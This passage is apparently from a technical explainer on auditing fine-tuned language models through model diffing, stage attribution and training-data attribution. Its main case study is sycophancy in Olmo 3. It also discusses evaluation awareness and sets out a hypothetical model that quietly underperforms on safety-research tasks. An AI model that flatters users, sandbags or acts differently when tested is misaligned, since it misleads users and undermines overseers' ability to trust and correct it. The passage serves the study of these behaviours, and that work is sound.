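Here h is the list of numbers, or vector, that layer ℓ produces at token position j. The researchers ran both models on 10,000 passages of web text and took the difference in h at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They then averaged these differences over the passages, which cancels most of what is specific to one passage and leaves whatever the fine-tuning added to all of them.

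The average is a vector of a thousand or more numbers that nobody can read directly, so the researchers interpret it in two ways. They insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and see which tokens the model produces. They also add it to the model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, a technique called steering. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered baking organism began to describe a "Cake Baking Method".

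Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent, GPT-5, and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents could send prompts but didn't see the activation results. The study used 33 organisms, built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Identified the broad objective | Scored at least 4 out of 5 |
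|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The middle figure of 91% uses a lenient threshold, since a score of 2 was enough to count as identifying the broad objective. For an organism with false beliefs about baking, the agent could score 2 by saying that the fine-tuning was about baking. To score higher, it had to identify specific false facts.

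More access didn't always give better results. Brzozowski and colleagues ran the Activation Difference Lens on their 20 organisms, where it averaged only 2.42 on their scale, which required exact details. On the smaller models, it also took about 170 times as long as comparing logits. An auditor who has both sets of weights should still start with the logits.

The trace exists because every fine-tuning document is about the same subject. The model can predict those documents better by keeping the subject active all the time, even on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the parent model's component. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them.

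### Learning a dictionary of features

A crosscoder is meant to separate the changes that an average merges into one vector per position. It is a small network that learns a single dictionary of features, each standing for a pattern in the activations, and uses it to describe both models.

The crosscoder takes the activations of both models on the same text and gives every feature a score for each model. It averages the two scores and keeps only the highest ones. From these it reconstructs each model's activations, using a separate vector for each feature in each model. If a feature matters to only one model, its vector for the other should be short. The relative decoder norm measures this:

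R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

The double bars mean the length of a vector. A feature whose vector has a length of 0.2 in the base model and 1.8 in the fine-tuned model has an R of 0.1, so it belongs mostly to the fine-tuned model. An R of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally.

A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations accurately. Capturing a small change between the models improves the reconstruction only a little, even if the change has a large effect on behaviour, so features common to both models tend to fill the dictionary. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) set aside 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a penalty when those features failed to reproduce the difference in activations. They also had each model answer 100,000 prompts, then ran both models on all the answers, so that the training text contained examples of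 how the models differ.

They tested ten organisms with up to 9 billion parameters. For each one, they took the three features that belonged most clearly to the fine-tuned model, steered with them, and read the text that activated them most. They found a feature responsible for the trained behaviour in all ten. Of the older crosscoders they tried, the best succeeded on six and the worst on four.

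Kassem and colleagues also describe this as a false positive rate of 0%, but they define a false positive as an organism where the method found nothing useful, which most people would call a miss. In most organisms, only the first of the three features consistently affected behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know the answer in advance should expect to check several features for each one that matters.

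The crosscoder produced no false differences when the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The values of R for the features set aside for differences all fell between 0.492 and 0.506. The training text for the ten organisms included their fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor rarely has, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

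A feature that looks new after fine-tuning may already have existed in the earlier model. The chat model that was fine-tuned to make the baking organism correctly rejected the claim that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. When the researchers steered it with the feature they had found, it accepted the claim. The chat model could already respond to this feature, and fine-tuning made the model use it routinely.

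Dictionary size can also affect what an auditor finds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a crosscoder trained on artificial data whose shared and exclusive features were known. With 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 true features, shared and exclusive features differed in how often they were active. With 4,096 entries for 450 true features, the difference disappeared. An auditor who had trained only the smaller dictionary could have mistaken the difference for a fact about the two models, which is a good reason to train dictionaries of more than one size.

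Stage-wise model diffing addresses another problem, which is that a feature may look different only because the text is different. The method starts with a dictionary for the base model alone and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, trains it further in three steps. It runs the base model on the fine-tuning data, then the fine-tuned model on the base model's data, and finally the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data. A feature that changes when the model changes, and not just when the text does, is more likely to result from the fine-tuning. "Stage" refers to these steps in training the dictionary, not to the model's SFT, DPO and RL stages. The method requires the fine-tuning data, so most outside auditors can't use it.

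### Comparing weights

All these comparisons can miss a change that doesn't show up on the text the auditor chose. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, find the changes in the weights first and use text only to interpret them. For a matrix of weights W,

ΔW = W_post − W_base = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts. When an activation points along vᵢ, part i adds a vector along uᵢ to the output, and σᵢ is the strength of that part. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest parts for each of two matrices in every layer.

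The researchers applied this method to the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are ordinary released models, not model organisms. Each model read the same million chat transcripts. For each direction, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the ten transcripts that matched the direction most and the ten that matched it least, and asked for a label of at most ten words. They counted how many labels contained certain keywords.

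| Keyword in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Math or formula | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The emoji count led to a finding that Zhong and Raghunathan believe was new. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The labels had correctly identified Qwen, but they did not show that OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama.

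OLMo's post-training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check their results against it. They had a language model classify 3,000 examples from OLMo's SFT and DPO data. Only about 0.1% concerned Midjourney, yet three directions had labels that mentioned it. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples, but no label mentioned it. The researchers suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much. The method may also have missed a change that was spread over many weak directions. In either case, an auditor can't conclude that a subject was absent from the training data just because no label mentions it.

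The labels also depend on the transcripts. All three models had Midjourney directions, which could partly reflect what people asked about in those chats. An auditor could label some random directions in the same layers to see which subjects also appear in those labels.

Auditors would not need a base model if they decomposed the final weights directly. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this to detect unusual inputs, and it worked perfectly on some models and little better than chance on others.

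### Using the base model in place of the parent

The organisms in these tests had known parents, usually a chat model that someone had fine-tuned. An auditor with a real model may have the base model but not the chat model that came between. Activation differences add along a lineage, just as log-ratios do:

h_ft − h_base = (h_ft − h_chat) + (h_chat − h_base)

The auditor wants to know the first term on the right but can measure only the sum of both terms. Minder and colleagues tested whether this matters, using five false-fact fine-tunes each of Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model. They calculated the activation differences from the base model instead of the chat model, then had the agents repeat their investigation.

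The trace was somewhat weaker, but the agents' grades did not differ significantly. The same substitution can reverse the sign of a reward margin, so a missing checkpoint may ruin one analysis but hardly affect another.

An example shows why substituting the base model for the true parent worked and when it would fail. Suppose narrow fine-tuning moves the average activation by 10 units, and chat tuning moves it by 3 in an unrelated, and therefore roughly perpendicular, direction. The difference from the base model is then √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4 units. Its cosine similarity with the narrow change is 10/10.4, or about 0.96, where 1 means the same direction, so the auditor sees almost the same change as with the true parent. If narrow fine-tuning had moved the average by only 2 units, the similarity would be about 0.55, and much of what the auditor saw would come from chat tuning.

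The result therefore applies when the training the auditor is studying left a much stronger trace than the stages the auditor can't separate from it. It doesn't show that an auditor could use the base model to identify what DPO changed after a large SFT stage.

### Why ordinary post-training is harder to read

Minder and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B to see whether chat tuning leaves a trace. They found little or no trace except at one token position in Qwen3, which yielded seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition". These phrases may have come from the chat data, but nobody outside Alibaba can check. The researchers didn't have the real training data for any of these models and used a public chat dataset instead, so they could have missed traces specific to one developer's data.

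Three models trained to interpret medical, food and satellite images fell in between. Each model's data covered one field but was more varied than the false-fact documents. The trace was faint but still helped the agent in some cases. Agents that saw the activation results and sent no prompts did better than black-box agents with 50 prompts. When the agents could send five prompts, they often abandoned a correct first guess.

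The variety of the data seems to explain much of this. In another experiment, the researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten documents substantially weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2. With twice as much ordinary text as documents, steering produced text that resembled the training documents about as little as the model's normal responses did.

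The false beliefs were much harder to remove than the trace. They weakened noticeably in the Llama model but far less in the Qwen and Gemma models. A developer who mixes the data in the usual way could therefore teach a model something and leave almost nothing for this method to find.

Ordinary post-training data is mixed. In Olmo 3 Think's SFT set, for example, safety prompts were a small minority. A change in how the model handles dangerous requests wouldn't help it predict a solution to an algebra problem, so training on the mixture doesn't favour keeping that change active on every text. Averaging over unrelated passages would then remove most of it. Minder and colleagues likewise consider their own model organisms unrealistically easy to read, and recommend that anyone who builds one mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

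Comparing logits works better when the fine-tuning data is mixed with ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on the same kind of mixtures, with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. At every ratio it found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and agents that saw the tokens scored higher. Diff Mining can detect when a very unlikely token becomes slightly more likely, a change that might be too small to affect an average activation. But each of these models had still learned about one subject. Even the hidden-belief organism's beliefs were all about AI reward models, and "AI" took the first four places on the token list.

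So the 91% success rate is a poor guide to an auditor's chance of finding an unknown change in a commercial chat model. *Watch the Weights* comes closest to a test on such models, and it found broad subjects and habits, such as emoji use, more readily than specific rules. A finding from one of these methods is useful if the auditor can confirm it by prompting the model, however the method performs elsewhere, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing changed.

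### Models with different architectures

Many new models have no closely related model that an outsider can download, so an auditor may want to compare a new model with a rival developer's. The two models' layers won't correspond and their tokenizers will usually differ, so the auditor can't subtract one model's weights or activations from the other's. A crosscoder can still work because it learns a separate mapping from each model into the shared dictionary.

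Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide a crosscoder's dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and features shared by both. The crosscoder can't use A's features to reconstruct B's activations, or B's features to reconstruct A's. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, after matching up stretches of text that the two tokenizers had split differently.

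The researchers first compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. They found that Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and Llama had one for American exceptionalism. Steering with the Qwen feature increased or decreased censorship on sensitive subjects. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B, and found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

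Nobody knows the full list of differences between two real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken measured their crosscoder's error rate on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. Their design recovered more of these 102 than older crosscoders did, especially when the dictionary was small, but in most cases it also wrongly labelled more features as exclusive to one model. They argue that this trade-off suits a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one. That is reasonable if the auditor has time to check every feature labelled exclusive.

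A comparison like this can show that Qwen3 8B has an internal feature that Llama lacks and that the feature affects Qwen's answers, but not that alignment training created it. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, and a feature for Chinese political views could come from the Chinese web pages Qwen was trained on. In this case, an auditor could also check Qwen3 8B's public base model. If the base model already has the feature, post-training didn't create it, though it may have strengthened it.

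### Successive releases behind an API

When a developer updates a model that is available only through an API, outsiders can do little more than compare the old and new responses. Kempf and colleagues did this with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025. They reported that the preview used more structured formatting and was less conversational than the stable release. Google hadn't documented either change.

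The researchers checked the formatting by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview's, and equations written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, appeared in 5.2% and 11.1%. A second method, which compared the features that a separate model detected in the responses, also detected the tables but represented them as more frequent pipe and hyphen characters. An auditor would probably find it more useful to have the change described as more tables, although the second method was better at detecting the mathematical notation.

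These counts are good evidence about what users of the two versions would see, but much weaker evidence about training. Google might have rewarded tables in RL, added them to the SFT data or distilled the preview from a model that used them often. It might also have changed instructions that the API adds to every prompt, which would involve no training. An auditor also can't conclude from the version names that the preview descends from the stable release. Both could descend separately from an earlier checkpoint, in which case some of the difference would come from training that only the stable version had.

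A developer can compare its own checkpoints from any point in a run. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how behaviour that suggests awareness of being tested emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outsider with API access to two releases could at most observe that one showed this behaviour more often.

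## Attributing a behaviour to a training stage

A developer who keeps every checkpoint can test for a behaviour after each stage and see when it appeared. An auditor who has just the base and final models can measure only the total change in the behaviour.

### What two endpoints can show

Suppose a model accepts a user's false claim in 5% of tests before post-training and in 30% afterwards. These three hypothetical training histories would all produce that 25-point rise.

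| History | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Effect of each stage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% | +25, 0, 0 |
| B | 5% | 15% | 30% | 30% | +10, +15, 0 |
| C | 5% | 50% | 25% | 30% | +45, −25, +5 |

In history C, DPO removed more than half of what SFT had added. A developer who saw only the 25-point rise and dropped DPO would probably make the model worse in history C, but would improve it in history B.

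The auditor knows only that the three effects add up to 25 points. A rate must stay between 0% and 100%, so the effect of SFT could be anywhere from −5 to +95 points. Sampling more responses from the two models measures the total more precisely but doesn't narrow that range. Log-ratios have the same limitation because they also add up across training stages.

Even with every checkpoint, which stage contributed most can depend on the scale used to measure the change. In history B, DPO added 15 percentage points and SFT added 10, but on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), SFT added 1.21 and DPO added 0.89. Percentage points measure how many more conversations show the behaviour, while log-odds are closer to how far training moved the model's internal scores. An auditor should publish the rate at every checkpoint so that readers can calculate the change on either scale.

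### Where open lineages change

Researchers who tested every stage of an open lineage have often found the largest change at SFT. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave four OLMo 2 7B checkpoints a memory test. Each prompt paired several names with one-word tasks and added distracting text, and the model then had to recall the task for one of the names. The base model failed 194 of 400 trials, the SFT model 58, the DPO model 49 and the final model 48. SFT therefore accounted for 93% of the drop in failures during post-training (136 of 146).

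SFT can improve a model on one task and make it worse on another. Laubrock asked models whether a German text came from a human or an AI, and measured their answers with d′, which is zero when the answers don't separate human from AI texts and negative when the model leans towards "AI" more for the human texts. On textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 8B scored +0.43 as a base model and −0.04 after SFT, then changed little over three more stages. OLMo 2 7B fell from −0.12 to −0.50 at SFT and finished at −0.44. But when Laubrock asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, SFT raised OLMo 2's score from 0.80 to 3.36 and Apertus's from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest score the test allowed.

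These measurements are sensitive to the prompt. Across six model families, the absolute difference between base and final models averaged 0.43, and putting the question before the text changed that difference by 0.30 on average. An auditor who uses only one prompt could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of a training stage.

Liu and colleagues found that seeing more of a game's history made models cooperate less, and that this effect grew at SFT and again at the later stage. They had copies of each of their 21 checkpoints play 200 rounds of games in which players can cooperate or look after themselves. The players saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the SFT models and 11 in the models from the later stage. In six of the seven lineages, the decline was larger after post-training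 than before. If post-training were equally likely to enlarge or shrink the decline, at least six lineages would show a larger one about 6% of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but could still be chance.

SFT also seems to shape how models represent being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to look for signs that a model recognized a test. Results from all the training checkpoints of two Olmo 3 models suggest that SFT is the critical stage for this representation. The models rarely expressed this awareness in words. In each of six models, a judge found no sign of it in more than 93% of 3,000 responses, so an auditor without access to activations would have had little to measure.

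Other results don't fit the pattern. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. Their score is the share of the gap to perfect prediction that the explanation closes, so raising accuracy from 70% to 79% closes 9 of the remaining 30 points and scores 30%. In Olmo 3, this score was flat or fell between pretraining and the finished base model, then rose through post-training. The 32-billion-parameter Think model reached its highest score, 34.3%, after the extra RL. However, Instruct-SFT scored lower than the Think-SFT checkpoint it started from, a drop that comparing only the endpoints would miss. Mayne and colleagues caution that these results may be specific to Olmo 3.

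An average over tasks can also hide the stage that matters for one of them. Karouzos and colleagues found that RL in Olmo 3 Instruct removed 5% of the base model's variety on average over 15 tasks, but 37% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some lost variety is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following benchmark, but only 38% on the coding benchmark MBPP.

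### Four stages for sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and many researchers blame it on preference training. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their preferences could learn to agree. In 2026, three teams tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and reached different conclusions about when sycophancy appears.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on every stage of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the score after preference training. They conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and SFT.

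That percentage makes SFT look more important than it sometimes was, because the base models already had high scores. On a benchmark that measures agreement with the user's opinions, Olmo 3 scored 71.6% as a base model, 79.6% after SFT, 81.8% after DPO and 93.5% after RL. The SFT model had 85% of the final score, but SFT added only 8.0 points, while RL added 11.7, more than half of the total increase. DPO added 2.2 points, which supports the claim that it did little here, but the paper's title and conclusion leave out RL.

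On another of the benchmarks, SFT reduced sycophancy. The rate at which Olmo 3 abandoned correct answers under pressure fell from 78.4% to 60.5%, and the later stages then raised it to 67.9%. An auditor comparing only the base and final models would see a 10.5-point improvement and miss the deterioration after SFT.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophantic agreement to DPO. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in their study answered correctly, then had the user object in one of 11 ways. Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO. RL hardly changed the rate.

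A much larger survey found that the main increase came before post-training. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages on short moral stories. They wrote the model's first verdict, "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then either disagreed or made a neutral remark. In Olmo 3 7B, disagreement raised the probability of abandoning the verdict by 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instruction data. Post-training then changed this effect by roughly 0.15 or less, lowering it in Instruct and raising it in Think.

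| Study | What the model gives way to | Largest increase in Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Cai | Disagreement with a verdict the researchers wrote | Mid-training, 0.24 to 0.59 |
| Yang and colleagues, social advice | The user's wish for approval | SFT, 52.9% to 83.9% |
| Blank and colleagues | Objections to its own correct answer | DPO, 12% to 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, opinions | The user's stated opinion | RL, 81.8% to 93.5% |

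Blank and colleagues' stage comparison began at SFT, so it can't rule out earlier changes. The rest of the disagreement probably comes from giving the same name to several behaviours. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separated two of these behaviours in 13 checkpoints from five other lineages. Deference means following a claim made in the prompt before the model answers. Every base model did this and gave more weight to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. Capitulation means dropping an answer the model has already given. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained checkpoint dropped them more often than its base model did.

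A benchmark will therefore tend to show sycophancy in the base model if the user's opinion comes before the model's answer, and to show it arising in post-training if the user objects afterwards. But Huang and Cai found that most of their model lineages already capitulated before post-training. One possible reason is that a base model abandons a verdict someone else wrote more easily than an answer it generated.

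Yao and colleagues also point out that the switching rate depends on both how strongly the model favoured its answer and how far the user's claim moved it. Suppose a base model favours the right answer by 2 units of log-odds, and a user's suggestion shifts it by 3 towards a wrong one, so the model switches. If SFT raises the initial lead to 4, the same shift no longer changes the answer. The switching rate falls even though the user's claim has as much influence as before.

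### Why a before-and-after comparison doesn't identify a cause

Testing two successive checkpoints shows when a behaviour changed, but not which part of the training changed it, because a new stage brings several changes at once. Between SFT and DPO, Olmo 3's developers changed the objective from imitation to comparison, chose a new set of prompts and used different models to write the responses. DPO also always came after SFT. If sycophancy increased after DPO, the cause could be the objective or the responses, or DPO may have increased it only because of what SFT had already taught the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha call their stage comparisons observational for this reason.

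The order matters because one stage can change the effect of a later one. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5% of a base model's outputs, in 10% after SFT alone, in 7% after RL alone and in 30% after SFT followed by RL. In sequence, SFT adds 5 points and RL adds 20. But leaving out SFT would lower the final rate by 23 points, and leaving out RL would lower it by 20. These reductions sum to 43 points, although the total rise is only 25, because the 18 points that require both stages are counted twice. No checkpoint can show how to divide those 18 points between SFT and RL.

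The measuring method can change between checkpoints too. Base models don't understand chat formatting, so Yang and colleagues gave them a plain question-and-answer prompt on the social advice benchmark and scored only their coherent responses. Some of the 31-point jump at SFT may come from this difference in method. Laubrock avoided the problem by giving base and post-trained models the same plain prompt.

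Probes can go out of date as well. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one on a base model and applied it to later checkpoints from an RL run on coding tasks. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they trained a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792, so about half of the apparent loss came from using an old probe.

In Liu and colleagues' games, all the players are copies of the same checkpoint, so replacing the checkpoint also replaces its opponents. A slight reluctance to cooperate could grow over 200 rounds as each copy reacts to the others. The researchers therefore ran separate tests in which they showed every checkpoint the same record of past rounds and compared only the next choice each one made.

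### Skipping a stage or running it again

A branch that skips a stage gives better evidence about what that stage did. Olmo 3's RL-Zero models were trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Karouzos and colleagues found that they kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, while Think and Instruct kept little more than a third. RL alone therefore can't be enough to cause the loss of variety in Think and Instruct. But the comparison doesn't prove that SFT causes it, because skipping SFT also removes much of what makes the model useful. When a judge compared stories with the base model's, Think and Instruct won more than 97% of the time, while RL-Zero won only about half.

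Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' responses less varied. When they forced the models to answer immediately, variety didn't recover at the SFT, DPO or RL stage. This rules out reasoning before answering as the main explanation, although training on reasoning examples could still be responsible.

Rerunning a training stage with one ingredient changed comes closest to identifying a cause. Blank and colleagues did this for Olmo 3's DPO stage, starting each run from the released SFT checkpoint. The original data contained 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected responses from the outputs of 23 models, and a further 10,000 pairs were longer conversations.

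DPO on the Qwen pairs alone produced more sycophancy than DPO on the full dataset. DPO on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the original increase. After training on the Qwen pairs with their original labels, the model abandoned correct answers 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected labels, it did so 0.6% of the time. Both runs used the same prompts and responses, so the difference must come from which model's responses the training favoured.

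They tested the objective in the same way. Fine-tuning the SFT model to imitate the preferred responses, without using the rejected ones, produced less than half of DPO's increase. Six other objectives that contrast good and bad responses produced increases at least as large as DPO's. The increase therefore depends heavily on the contrast, but doesn't require DPO's particular formula.

This seems to happen because the larger Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. A model that learns to prefer one writer over the other picks up this difference along with the difference in quality. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on different pairs of writers, and the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the results.

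In Tülu 3, the official DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy. Replacing the responses in its DPO data with those from the Qwen pair raised sycophancy to more than double the SFT level. So DPO at the same point in the same lineage can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the data.

*Value Drifts* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set the values models express, and that training on popular preference datasets then changed them very little, because the preferred and rejected responses expressed much the same values. Synthetic data with a wider gap between the two overrode what SFT had taught. An auditor who looked only at the popular datasets might wrongly conclude that preference training can't change a model's values.

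Laubrock used controls to test a single ingredient of SFT. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations under five conditions. One version had no additions. The others each had 1,994 extra examples, about 9% of the total, built from news articles:

- correct labels saying whether a human or an AI wrote the text
- labels that treated formal writing as AI-written
- random labels
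- an unrelated question about the same texts.

The last two conditions matter because any extra practice at judging texts might have changed the answers. Laubrock trained each version three times with different random seeds. Training on correct labels improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook writing but reversed its judgments of chat messages, where the features that indicated AI writing in news articles suggested the opposite. A small part of the SFT data can therefore set the direction of a behaviour, and that direction can differ between kinds of text. These runs used small adapters, so they don't show how much the same examples would matter in full-scale SFT.

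An outside auditor needs the stage's starting checkpoint and training data to run such experiments. A university group can repeat DPO or SFT on a 7-billion-parameter model, but almost nobody outside a large developer could repeat the RL of a leading model.

### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Stage attribution leaves open which examples in the stage were responsible. TracIn, a method that researchers at Google introduced in 2020, estimates this from checkpoints. A gradient is a list showing how a small change in each weight would change the model's loss, or error. When a training step uses example z, it moves the weights a small distance against that example's gradient. If a test case z′ has a similar gradient, the step lowers the loss on the test case as well. The reduction is roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients, so summing over the run gives a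 score:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

Here wₜ is the set of weights at checkpoint t, ηₜ is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. A positive score means the example made the test behaviour more likely, and a negative score means less likely. A few dozen checkpoints can stand in for all the training steps if the gradients change slowly between them. For an alignment audit, z′ might be a prompt followed by a flattering answer.

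This invented case has two weights, two checkpoints and a learning rate of 0.01 throughout.

| | Early gradient | Late gradient | Score from both checkpoints | Score from the last only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test case | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | | |
| Example P | (3, 1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Example Q | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Most of the behaviour came from training on example P early in the run. By the end, the model had learned P so well that P's gradient was almost zero. An auditor with only the last checkpoint would rank example Q above P, although P's total score is ten times as high as Q's. The final gradients measure only how sensitive the finished model is to each example.

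Some errors remain even with additional checkpoints. Most language model training uses an optimizer that rescales each step, so the plain gradient only approximates the actual update. The auditor also has to use the right loss for each stage. The gradient of a DPO example, for instance, depends on the reference model.

Some behaviours may not come from any small group of training examples. Blank and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 DPO data for conversations in which a user corrects a fact, and found 11 among about 260,000 pairs. None of the 11 showed the assistant giving in to a false correction. They also removed up to 60,000 pairs flagged by a probe-based attribution method, but this had little effect on sycophancy, even though the method works well for other behaviours. Each pair seems to reflect a little of the difference between the two Qwen models that wrote the responses, and these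 small effects add up over the whole dataset. For a behaviour like this, a list of the most influential examples would mislead an auditor, who would do better to ask which models wrote the data.

### A developer with every checkpoint

Even a developer with every checkpoint may not find the cause of a behaviour. In a hypothetical case, a developer suspects that its model holds back on some work without saying so. In a test, the model completes 40% of a set of coding tasks when they are described as ordinary product work, and 30% of the same tasks when they are described as safety research. The developer's previous model shows no such gap.

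The developer then runs the same test on its internal checkpoints. The gap is close to zero after SFT and widens steadily during RL, so the developer knows when the behaviour grew but not why.

If a model avoids certain work more often as RL proceeds, there are several possible explanations. The scorer may have given higher rewards to responses that avoided the work. RL may also have strengthened ethical objections the model had learned earlier, or made it better at acting on them without saying so. More checkpoints from the same run would show more precisely when the behaviour grew, but each explanation could produce the same curve. To distinguish them, the developer could rerun part of the RL without the tasks suspected of rewarding avoidance, or run the same RL from a checkpoint trained without the material behind those objections.

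An outsider with API access could in principle find the 10-point gap by writing matched tasks, and could compare the model with the previous one. But they couldn't trace the gap to RL, because the two models may differ in pretraining data, SFT data and much else, and the comparison doesn't show that one was trained from the other.

### Applying open-lineage findings to closed models

Most of the stage studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the lineages had one large SFT stage followed by fairly short preference training or RL. Leading commercial models go through repeated rounds of post-training and may learn from separate specialist models. Studies often find that SFT causes most of the change in behaviour, but this may be partly because SFT made up most of the post-training in the models they studied. Olmo 3's largest Think model had a longer RL run and made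 most of its safety gains during RL.

The findings don't transfer reliably even between open models. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both come from the Allen Institute, but on the same test DPO slightly reduced sycophancy in one and more than doubled it in the other. Across 29 lineages, Huang and Cai found that post-training typically changed the effect of disagreement by 0.11, in either direction. An auditor who assumed that a closed model followed the average lineage might get even the direction of the change wrong.

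Two models can have similar average scores and still fail on different questions. Huang and Cai also recorded how strongly a released model gave way under pressure on each of 240 moral stories, then tried to predict this pattern from other checkpoints, after adjusting for how each checkpoint behaved without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Using a sibling, which started from the same Llama base model but went through different post-training, removed 19%. At 70 billion parameters, the stage before the final Tülu 3 model identified the stories on which the final model gave way most with a precision of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for a sibling.

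A closed model usually has no public base model, so an open lineage is likely to be a worse guide to it than a sibling model would be. Knowing which questions Olmo 3 gives in on does little to help auditors choose questions for testing a commercial assistant.

Findings about mechanisms are more likely to transfer, particularly when researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change too. Blank and colleagues' result held in both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. It suggests that when any developer trains on contrasting responses from a strong and a weak model, the new model should give in to users more often if the strong model does so more often than the weak one. An auditor can't test this prediction on a closed model without knowing which models wrote its preference data, but they can ask the developer. Until the developer answers, the auditor can report that the model is sycophantic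 and that preference training is one possible cause, but can't attribute the sycophancy to a particular stage.

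## Working around a missing checkpoint

An auditor who needs a checkpoint that the developer won't supply can try to rebuild it, train a substitute model, or infer what data the missing stage used. The auditor can also study the final model by itself or compare it with the developer's other releases.

| Workaround | What the auditor needs | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the parent's weights | Several lightly fine-tuned models with the same parent | Nearly exact weights, in a narrow case |
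| Restore base-model behaviour | Final weights and ordinary text | Outputs like those of a base model |
| Train a stand-in | A public base model and similar public data | A sibling of the missing checkpoint |
| Infer the training data | Original weights, final weights and a large collection of text | Text that has a similar effect in training |
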